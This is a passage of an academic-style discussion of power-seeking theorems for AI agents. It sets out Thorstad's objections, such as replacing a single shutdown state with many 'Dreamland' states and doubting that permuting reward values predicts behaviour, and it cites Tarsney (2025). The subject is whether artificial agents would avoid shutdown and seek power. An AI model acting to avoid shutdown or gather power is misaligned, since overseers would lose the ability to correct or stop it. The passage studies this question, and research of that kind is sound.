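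Another objection is that the result depends on how we count states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. In the example with A and B, two thirds of permutations favour continuing, but only one sixth do if we replace shutdown with ten states in which the agent can settle.

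A defender can reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the original style of argument, which inferred behaviour from the number of states. A more modest defence is to count states separately only if the process that sets the rewards could assign them different values. If that process cannot distinguish one way of being shut down from another, shutdown is a single state and the original count stands, but this has to be established for each system.

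Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its values. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if those values were swapped, but it does not follow that the person could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly makes a crime more likely. Thorstad argues that the same is true of a capable agent that has learned from reasonably good training data.

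This objection is strongest when training gives an agent extensive information about which outcomes people want. It is weaker when designers choose a reward for a narrow task without considering shutdown, because then shutdown may be no more likely than any other state to receive the highest reward. Turner and colleagues expect future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may have limited predictive value because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.
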